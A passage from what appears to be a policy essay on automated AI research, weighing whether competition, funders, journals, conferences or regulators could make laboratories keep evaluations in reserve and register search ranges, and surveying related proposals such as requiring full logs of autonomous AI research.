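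Competition makes laboratories reluctant to keep a reserve. *The ai research experimentation problem*, a blog post by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, describes managers who fear that rigorous experiments slow them down and staff whose rewards depend on top scores, though this is an investor's impression rather than a survey. A laboratory gets the benefits of its own reserve, so it has some reason to keep one even if its rivals don't, but that reason disappears when a deadline is close and only the best score counts.

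Funders could pay for the additional evaluations, so that careful applicants would not have to offer less research for the same money. Funders' rules would not apply to companies that finance their own work.

Journals and conferences could require proof that authors registered the ranges before the search. They see a project only when it is finished, so the registration would need a date that an outsider can verify. Authors who dislike the rule can submit to another conference or publish online without review, so a conference that acts alone risks losing papers. Authors would have fewer alternatives if several large conferences adopted the rule together.

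A regulator can require a reserve from all competitors in its territory at once, which removes the disadvantage of being the only careful company there. It would still have to decide what counts as an automated search, and companies could move the work abroad or keep it secret. US nuclear law already requires sensitivity studies for certain safety calculations, where an error could endanger the public. The same requirement would be hard to justify for an agent that tunes an advertising model, so a regulator would do better to start with systems whose failures could injure people.

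A brief search of papers and websites found no proposal that automated research be required to reserve evaluations for explanation. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code of research that AI systems carry out autonomously, which comes closest to the rule about records.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* comes closest to proposing a fixed share. It suggests that every k-th attempt should introduce a mechanism the agent has not tried before, whatever its estimated chance of success. The purpose is to help a stuck agent make progress again. Like the diversity requirement in Li's campaign, this rule would not produce an even sample. The researchers observed a single run of one agent and offer the idea as a hypothesis to test.
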